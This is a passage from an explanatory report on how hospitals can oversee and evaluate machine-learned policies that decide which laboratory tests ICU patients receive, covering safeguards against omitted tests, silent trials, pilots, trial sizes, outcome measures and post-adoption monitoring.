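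Regulators can also relax oversight in stages, as Utah is doing in a prescribing pilot that Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026. A hospital that did the same with an ordering policy might have a physician approve every list of tests for the first 100 patients, review the lists afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. Even with no errors in the first 500 patients, the true error rate could be as high as 0.6%, and fatal omissions would matter even at a much lower rate. The physician would also have to review the tests that the software did not order, since a sample of its orders would not include them.

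### Oversight that can catch an omission

Clinicians need the authority to add any test at any time without giving a reason, including tests not on the policy's menu. Adding a test should take no more steps than accepting the policy's proposed list. Nurses also need a quick way to add tests, because they are often the first to see a patient's condition change. A hospital should not set targets for how often staff accept the policy's advice, since the easiest way to meet them is to stop questioning the advice.

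The screen should list the tests that the policy has withheld next to the ones it has ordered. For each withheld test, it should show the last result, its age, the reason for withholding the test and the time when it is due. If the policy withholds four tests a day for each of 20 patients, staff have 80 entries to review, which takes more than 13 minutes at ten seconds each. The list should therefore start with tests that a clinician had ordered and tests whose last result was abnormal or is now old. The wording also matters, given how physicians reacted to the list of options to avoid. "Potassium last measured 14 hours ago, due at 18:00" helps a doctor judge whether to order the test sooner, while "potassium not needed" discourages them from ordering it.

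Every decision to withhold a test should expire after a set time. The software should then order the test rather than send a reminder, because staff may ignore a reminder just as they ignored the procalcitonin prompts. The clock should start at the last valid result, since an ordered sample may clot or never reach the laboratory. Some events should end the withholding early, such as a fall in blood pressure, a new drug that affects the kidneys or a nurse's concern. Clinicians should set these limits for each test, and the policy should not be able to extend them. The rule-based minimum applies throughout, regardless of the policy's output.

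The system also needs to fail safely. An empty list could mean that the patient needs no tests or that the software has crashed, so the screen must distinguish the two. A partial failure is harder to spot. If the connection to the laboratory breaks, the policy may keep running on old results as if nothing had changed. The software should check the age of its data before each decision. If the data are too old, it should alert staff and return to the unit's ordinary order set, which may include too many tests but is unlikely to leave out the common ones. Staff also need to practise ordering tests without the policy, so a unit could switch it off on planned days.

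## What evidence to ask for before clinical use

Bedside safeguards limit the harm a bad ordering policy can do, but a hospital also needs to know whether the policy is good enough to use. The most relevant experience comes from ICUs that have cut testing without a learned policy.

### Programmes that cut testing without a learned policy

Devis and colleagues collected 45 studies of ICU testing, most of them about education, written guidance, feedback or limits on orders. Testing typically fell by about 30%. No successful programme that measured safety reported worse patient outcomes.

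| What the unit did | Comparison | Change in testing | Safety findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended routine panels and ran only tests the team asked for (30 beds, 5,102 patients) | Before and after | Routine tests per admission fell from 47.0 to 24.9 | No rise in deaths or length of stay |
| Education, daily feedback and an end to routine orders (18 beds) | Before and after | Tests per patient per day fell from 39.4 to 26.9 | No rise in deaths or length of stay |
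| Local guidance and monthly teaching (25 beds, 1,117 patients) | Before and after | 38% fewer tests | No rise in deaths, transfusions or critical values |
| Guidance on clotting tests (23 beds, 253 patients) | Before and after, with other tests as a control | 64% fewer clotting tests, 15% fewer control tests | No rise in bleeding |
| Audit and guidance on detailed blood counts (25 beds) | A second unit with 46 beds | 20% fewer during the programme, 19% fewer two months later | No delay in diagnosing sepsis |

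*A Machine Learning-Based Guide for Repeated Laboratory Testing in Pediatric Emergency Departments* (Shuchami, Lazebnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a paediatric ICU that limited certain tests to one order a day and made staff reconsider daily whether they were needed. Testing fell, stays became shorter and mortality did not rise.

These results are good evidence that ICUs can do without many of the tests they order, but weaker evidence of how much each programme achieved, because most studies compared a unit only with its own past. In the blood count study, testing had fallen by 19% two months after the programme, both in the unit that took part and in the unit that did not. Devis and colleagues describe the overall quality of the study designs as poor and cannot rule out that unsuccessful or harmful programmes went unpublished. Only ten of the 45 studies checked whether the effect lasted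 a year.

Some of the safety findings are also weaker than they look. A unit that runs 38% fewer tests has fewer chances to find a critical value, so finding no rise in critical values does little to show that the change was safe. In the clotting study, the unit treated 153 patients after the change. Even if none of them had bled, the true bleeding rate could have been as high as 2%.

This evidence is hard to apply to a learned policy mainly because people chose which tests to drop. They could see the patient and reorder a test if they changed their minds. In the 25-bed unit that cut testing by 38%, the guidance let nurses send emergency tests on their own judgement. When another unit set minimum intervals between repeat tests, orders for its bone panel fell by 76%, but separate orders for calcium and albumin, two tests in that panel, rose by 110%, evidently because doctors still wanted those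 values.

Evidence that less testing can be safe doesn't apply to a policy until someone has checked which results that policy would miss. Suppose 1,000 tests would show 20 dangerous results. Doctors skip 300 of the tests and miss one of those results, while a policy skips a different 300 and misses six. Both cut testing by 30%, and comparing deaths in one unit would probably not reveal the difference.

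### A learned alert on ordinary wards

As of early December 2026, nobody has published a study in which a learned ordering policy influenced which tests intensive care patients received, or even a silent trial of such a policy. Few AI systems of any kind get that far in intensive care. In *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) found 1,263 studies of AI in intensive care published between July 2020 and June 2024. Only 25 had reached real-time testing or a later stage, and none described a system in full routine use. In a planned American trial, the MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*, doctors will receive a language model's advice on 1,000 ICU patients. The researchers will count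 medical errors and measure diagnostic accuracy, but they will not study test ordering.

*SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best prospective evidence on learned test recommendations. It reports a randomised pilot on ordinary wards at Stanford, for which intensive care patients were not eligible. The model predicts whether a patient's next complete blood count will stay within a range that clinicians agreed to call stable. If a doctor places a repeating order and the model predicts stability, the doctor sees an alert that suggests stopping the repeats, and can dismiss it.

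The pilot covered 9,270 admissions in eight units of two hospitals between August 2024 and March 2025. In the 52 hours after an alert, patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts, compared with 1.82 in the control group. This is 15% lower, or about one fewer count for every four alerts. Liang and colleagues found no adverse effect on their secondary safety outcomes.

This is a real achievement, because a learned recommendation changed what doctors ordered and the researchers measured the change against a randomised control group. The evidence on safety is more limited, because the alert affects only patients for whom it appears. In its first months, it appeared for 146 of the more than 9,500 patients the software screened. Harm to a few patients would be hard to see among thousands who never had an alert.

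The model also separated stable from unstable counts less well than its headline accuracy suggests. In those first months, 87% of the counts that followed a prediction of stability were stable. But the published error rates imply that about 83% of all the counts were stable, so a prediction of stability raised the chance of a stable count by only four percentage points. The model also predicted stability for 56% of the counts that turned out to be unstable. An unstable count need not be dangerous, and doctors could dismiss the alert, often on grounds of medical necessity. The same performance would be much harder to accept in an ICU, where far more results are abnormal.

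The pilot also doesn't show that the learning was necessary, because the control group had no alert at all. Simple reminders can reduce redundant testing too. The systematic review *Laboratory test ordering in inpatient hospitals* describes a randomised trial with more than 11,000 inpatients in which a fixed rule flagged any test repeated too soon. Doctors cancelled 69% of the flagged orders. The laboratory performed 27% of redundant tests in the reminder group and 51% in the control group. These figures are not comparable with Stanford's 15%, because they count only orders that broke the rule. But a trial of a learned policy should include a third group that gets simple rules. Otherwise a hospital might pay for a complicated model when any alert that made doctors reconsider would have worked as well.

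### An order for the evidence

A developer can arrange studies so that serious faults come to light before many patients are exposed to them.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Whether predictions hold up on another hospital's records | What would have happened under the policy's orders |
| Clinicians' review of disagreements | Whether experts think a dropped test mattered | Reasons for testing that nobody recorded |
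| Silent trial | Whether the software works on live data, and which existing results it would lose | Results of tests that nobody ordered, and how staff would react |
| Advisory pilot with stopping rules | How staff use the advice, and common problems | Rare harms |
| Randomised trial | Effects on detection, treatment and blood loss, and perhaps on deaths | Effects elsewhere, or after the policy changes |
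| Monitoring | Slow changes and rare events | Their cause, if no comparison group remains |

Setting a pass mark for each stage in advance matters more than the order of the stages. Without one, people tend to respond to a disappointing result by making a small adjustment and trying again.

### Other hospitals' records and expert reviewers

External validation means running the policy, unchanged, on records from a hospital whose data were not used to train it. In the review by Berkhout and colleagues, 24% of studies had done this. It can expose faults such as that of Huang and colleagues' haemoglobin model, which abstained less often than intended at a second hospital. Since 46% of the ICU models in the review used some version of MIMIC, a developer who trained on those records should look for data from a different hospital.

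A good result at a second hospital does not by itself show that a system benefits patients. VentPilot, an offline reinforcement learning system for ventilator settings, came out in October 2026 with validation in Seoul and at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more days off the ventilator in a group of 283 and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that nobody had assigned any of these patients to treatment guided by the system.

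Patients who are recovering need few tests, so both their doctors and a learned policy will order few. Patients whose doctors' orders matched the policy will then tend to have good outcomes, even if the policy contributes nothing.

Expert review is a more direct way to judge whether a particular omission would have mattered. In *Conditional outlier detection for clinical alerting* (2026), reviewers judged the usefulness of 222 alerts about unusual decisions in the care of 100 patients. Of these alerts, 101 were about a laboratory test that clinicians had not ordered. To review an ordering policy, experts would mostly judge the reverse case, tests that clinicians ordered and the policy left out. The researchers chose the 222 alerts from 3,768 candidates. Reviewing a selection like this can reveal faults, but researchers can estimate an overall error rate from it only if they know how likely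 each case was to be chosen.

*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* is a good example of how to blind the reviewers. Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits. For each visit, they saw a list of diagnoses and orders from one of two models or from the treating clinician, without knowing which. They marked the items they disagreed with and added any that were missing.

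The main measure was the sum of the two kinds of error, and the researchers treated sources as equivalent if they differed by less than one disagreement per visit. An evaluation of an ICU policy should count missed tests separately and use a much tighter margin for them. A policy that missed one more needed test per patient every day would be far worse than ExOSITO, which missed 0.67 a day in total.

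Reviewers should see the record only up to the moment of the decision and judge whether the test was warranted before they learn the result. Otherwise a test looks wasteful because the potassium came back normal, or obviously necessary because it came back high. Once they have seen the result, they can judge whether it would have changed treatment. Panels also need ICU nurses, who know how much of what they notice is never recorded.

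### What a silent trial can measure

The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) calls a silent trial, in which staff can't see the software's output, a key first step before a model influences care. Such a trial reveals faults that don't show up in tidy research data, such as late results, mismatched units and patients who appear twice after a transfer.

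Before a policy goes live, the results of tests that clinicians order but the policy would have withheld show what information the hospital would have lost. Suppose the policy would withhold 80 tests a day in a 20-bed unit and clinicians order half of them anyway. After 75 days, there would be 3,000 results. If none is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous results among such tests is probably below one in 1,000. Collecting as many results through random checks on a live policy could take years.

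A silent trial provides no evidence about the 40 tests a day that neither the clinicians nor the policy would order, or about tests that the policy would add. It therefore measures harm only relative to current practice and cannot reveal needs that everyone overlooks. Running a few extra, randomly chosen tests on leftover blood would begin to provide this missing evidence.

The other gap, which also affects studies of old records, is that the policy still receives results from tests it would have skipped. A low potassium from a test it would have skipped at 06:00 can prompt it to order another at noon, which makes its ordering look timely. Developers can correct for this by running a second copy of the policy on the same record with the results of skipped tests removed. If the two copies start to choose different tests after a few days, part of the first copy's performance depends on tests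 that only the clinicians ordered.

### Advisory pilots and when to stop them

An advisory pilot shows the recommendations to staff for the first time. The main question is how staff use them, and they may hardly use them at all. ReachMD, a medical education service, describes a randomised trial in a Dutch emergency department with 1,303 patients. For half of them, doctors could see a machine-learning risk score after making a preliminary plan. The score rarely changed management, and admissions, length of stay and ICU use were similar in the two groups.

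If doctors reorder every test that an ordering policy withholds, its omissions cannot harm patients, so a pilot that finds no harm shows nothing about the policy's safety. A pilot report must therefore give the number and type of tests that were actually dropped for its claims about harm to be credible.

Doctors' reactions can also change over time. They may check the first 50 lists carefully and the next 500 hardly at all, or learn which recommendations to distrust. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) examines whether trials measure how each person's reactions change as they make more decisions with an algorithm. A pilot should run long enough to compare a doctor's first week with the third month, and should include night shifts and new staff.

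Choosing a stopping rule requires calculating how often it would trigger by chance and how often it would detect a real increase in harm. Suppose staff in a unit normally discover an average of two seriously late results a month. A rule that pauses the policy at six or more in a month would trigger by chance in fewer than 2% of months, but if the policy doubled the true rate to four, the rule would trigger in only about one month in five. A limit of 12 over three months would have about the same rate of false alarms and would detect a doubling more than half the time.

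Counts of this size take too long to accumulate to be the only protection. If a patient has a cardiac arrest, dies or needs an emergency procedure after a test is omitted, the protocol should also stop the policy from withholding that test until a panel independent of the developer has reviewed the case. It makes sense to limit the pause to that test, since a problem with omitting potassium tests is no reason to restore daily liver panels.

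### How many patients a trial needs

A trial meant to show that a policy does not raise mortality must first settle how large a rise it aims to exclude. Suppose 12% of patients die under usual ordering and the researchers want to rule out a rise to 13%. The number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the usual mortality, 0.12, and d is the rise to exclude, 0.01. The 1.96 keeps the chance of passing a policy that really does raise mortality by one point at 2.5%. The 0.84 gives a harmless policy an 80% chance of passing. The formula gives about 16,600 patients per group, or 33,200 altogether.

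That would be an exceptionally large trial for this field. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) searched for randomised trials up to November 2025 and found ten, with a total of about 100,000 patients. Eight reported an improvement in some part of the care process, such as earlier recognition of deterioration. Two reported fewer deaths.

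A policy that caused five extra deaths per 1,000 patients would still pass even a trial of 33,200 patients more than one time in four. To exclude a rise of one death per 1,000, the trial would need 100 times as many patients, or about 1.7 million per group.

The numbers grow again if researchers randomise whole units. They have a good reason to do so, because a doctor who sees the policy's advice for one patient may order differently for the patient in the next bed. This makes the two groups more alike, and in a trial that sets out to show no difference, such blurring favours the policy. But patients in one ICU share staff and habits, so each adds less information than a patient from somewhere new. The required number rises by a factor of

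1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per unit and ρ (rho) measures how alike patients in the same unit are in their outcomes. With 500 patients per unit and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is about 6. The trial would then need some 99,000 patients per group, spread over about 200 ICUs in each.

Units can instead alternate between periods with and without the policy. Each unit then serves as its own comparison, so the trial usually needs far fewer units. However, habits formed in one period may last into the next.

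Hospitals can make large trials cheaper by running them inside the record system. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* describes how UCLA did this with an alert against repeating HbA1c, a test of long-term blood sugar, within 30 days. When a doctor began such an order, the software enrolled the patient and randomly chose whether to show the alert or only log the patient as a control. The same arrangement would suit a learned policy, since the control group also serves as a silent trial in which clinicians order as they normally would and the results show what information the policy would have missed.

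### Measures that respond sooner than mortality

A skipped test can lead to death by leaving an abnormality unseen for longer, which delays treatment and lets the patient's condition worsen. Late detection, late treatment and deterioration are each more common than death from the same cause, so a trial can detect a change in them with far fewer patients.

A trial can test whether a policy delays the detection of dangerous potassium levels. The exact time when potassium crossed the limit is unknown, but the trial can record the hours between the last safe result and the first dangerous one. If this gap averaged eight hours under usual ordering and 12 under the policy, with a standard deviation of eight hours, about 63 dangerous results in each group would give 80% power to detect the difference. If one patient in 20 has such a result, the trial would need about 1,260 patients per group, which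 a few ICUs could enrol within a year or two.

Detection time can make a bad policy look good because it leaves out episodes that no test caught. If a patient's potassium rises and falls again between two widely spaced tests, the episode never enters the data. Both groups therefore need the same reference tests, at the same times, in a random sample of patients. Counting the dangerous values in these reference tests gives a measure that doesn't depend on how often each group had other tests.

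| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect dangerous results | Hours from the last safe result to the first dangerous one | Episodes between tests go uncounted |
| Rescue orders | Urgent orders for tests that the policy withheld, with their results | A low count may mean that nobody is checking |
| Delayed treatment | Hours from the first recorded sign to treatment | Fewer tests can also delay the first recorded sign |
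| Blood volume | Millilitres drawn per patient per day, including discarded blood | Smaller tubes reduce it without any change in ordering |

Three of the programmes that Devis and colleagues reviewed used a similar measure to rescue orders, counting urgent laboratory orders after the change, and found no increase. For a learned policy, the results of rescue orders matter more than their number. One dangerous result in forty rescue orders suggests that doctors are being cautious, while six in only ten orders suggests that the policy is missing sick patients.

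The evidence should include the volume of blood drawn, because drawing less blood is the benefit patients were promised. The main result of Stanford's pilot was the number of tests, which does not show how much less blood staff drew. If a trial finds 20% fewer tests but no reduction in blood volume or needle sticks, patients have taken on risk so that the hospital could save some laboratory charges.

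Researchers should avoid outcomes that depend on blood tests. Doctors often diagnose acute kidney injury from a rise in creatinine, so a policy that orders fewer creatinine tests will seem to prevent kidney injury. Counting the patients who start dialysis, have a cardiac arrest or receive a transfusion is more reliable, although the decision to transfuse usually follows a haemoglobin result.

A policy may improve some of these measures and worsen others. For example, it might save 10 mL of blood a day but delay detection of high potassium by half an hour. Clinicians and patient representatives should decide before the trial which trade-offs they would accept, because afterwards those with more invested in the policy will find reasons to accept whatever it achieved.

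### Monitoring after adoption

A trial tests one version of a policy in particular hospitals for a limited time. According to HealthExec's *AI in the ICU*, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) consider continuous evaluation essential in critical care and criticise regulation for lacking a route for models that change. Their recommendations came from expert discussion without a formal grading of evidence, but the concern is well founded for test ordering, because the policy affects which test results are available to reveal its mistakes.

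Monitoring relies mainly on random checks of withheld tests, and hospitals gain a lot by pooling the results. If 20 hospitals each check five withheld potassium tests a week, they have 3,000 results after 30 weeks. If none of those results is dangerous, they can rule out a rate of dangerous values above about one in 1,000. They should also publish each hospital's figures, because a faulty laboratory connection at one site would barely affect the total.

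An updated policy needs its own evidence before it replaces the old one. The hospital can run the new version silently alongside the old one, and clinicians can review the tests on which the two disagree. This review may be enough if the update changes only a few tests. But if the new version withholds a test that the old one always ordered, the hospital has no trial evidence for that omission and should go back to a pilot.

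Monitoring detects changes well but does not reliably identify their causes. If late detections rise in January, the cause may be the policy, influenza or a shortage of nurses. A hospital can distinguish between these by keeping ordinary ordering in some units or during some randomly chosen weeks. Most hospitals will be reluctant to maintain two systems indefinitely, but doing so is justified for at least the first year.

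### Reporting standards and the IMPACT framework

Several standards set out what researchers should report at each stage. TRIPOD covers prediction models, and readers can use PROBAST to judge whether such a study is biased. DECIDE-AI covers early live use of decision support. For trials, *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* names SPIRIT-AI for protocols and CONSORT-AI for results, and notes that such guidelines mainly standardise reporting and the description of methods.

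Researchers often ignore reporting standards. Berkhout and colleagues found that 16% of ICU studies mentioned any reporting standard, and they rated 53% of the development studies as having a high risk of bias. Munoz and colleagues found that even randomised trials often left out where the data came from, which version of the algorithm ran, or how people used it. Leaving out the version number can make the results of an ordering policy's trial impossible to apply, because nobody can tell whether the policy on sale is the one that was tested.

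Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026) present the newest framework made for intensive care in *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*. It has 21 items in six domains for judging generative AI that supports clinical decisions. A multinational group of experts rated the proposals, and their agreement on the domains averaged 89.3%. Three of the 24 candidate items were dropped because they lacked consensus and overlapped with others.

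IMPACT would apply to a language model that recommends tests in an ICU. ExOSITO and the two earlier ordering systems are outside its stated scope because they are not generative AI in this sense, although a hospital could borrow from it. The agreement figures show that experts think the items are relevant. Establishing whether systems that score well on them are safer for patients would require follow-up of systems in use.

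None of these standards is specific to test ordering, and a developer could follow them all without ever stating how long the policy left patients without a potassium result. A hospital should therefore ask for some further figures, separately for each test:

- the number of tests withheld, and how many of them clinicians ordered anyway
- the longest gap between results, as well as the average
- the number of dangerous values found by random checks, with the number of checks
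- the rule-based minimum in force during the study, and every occasion on which the software failed to apply it
- the change in blood draws and blood volume, measured at the bedside
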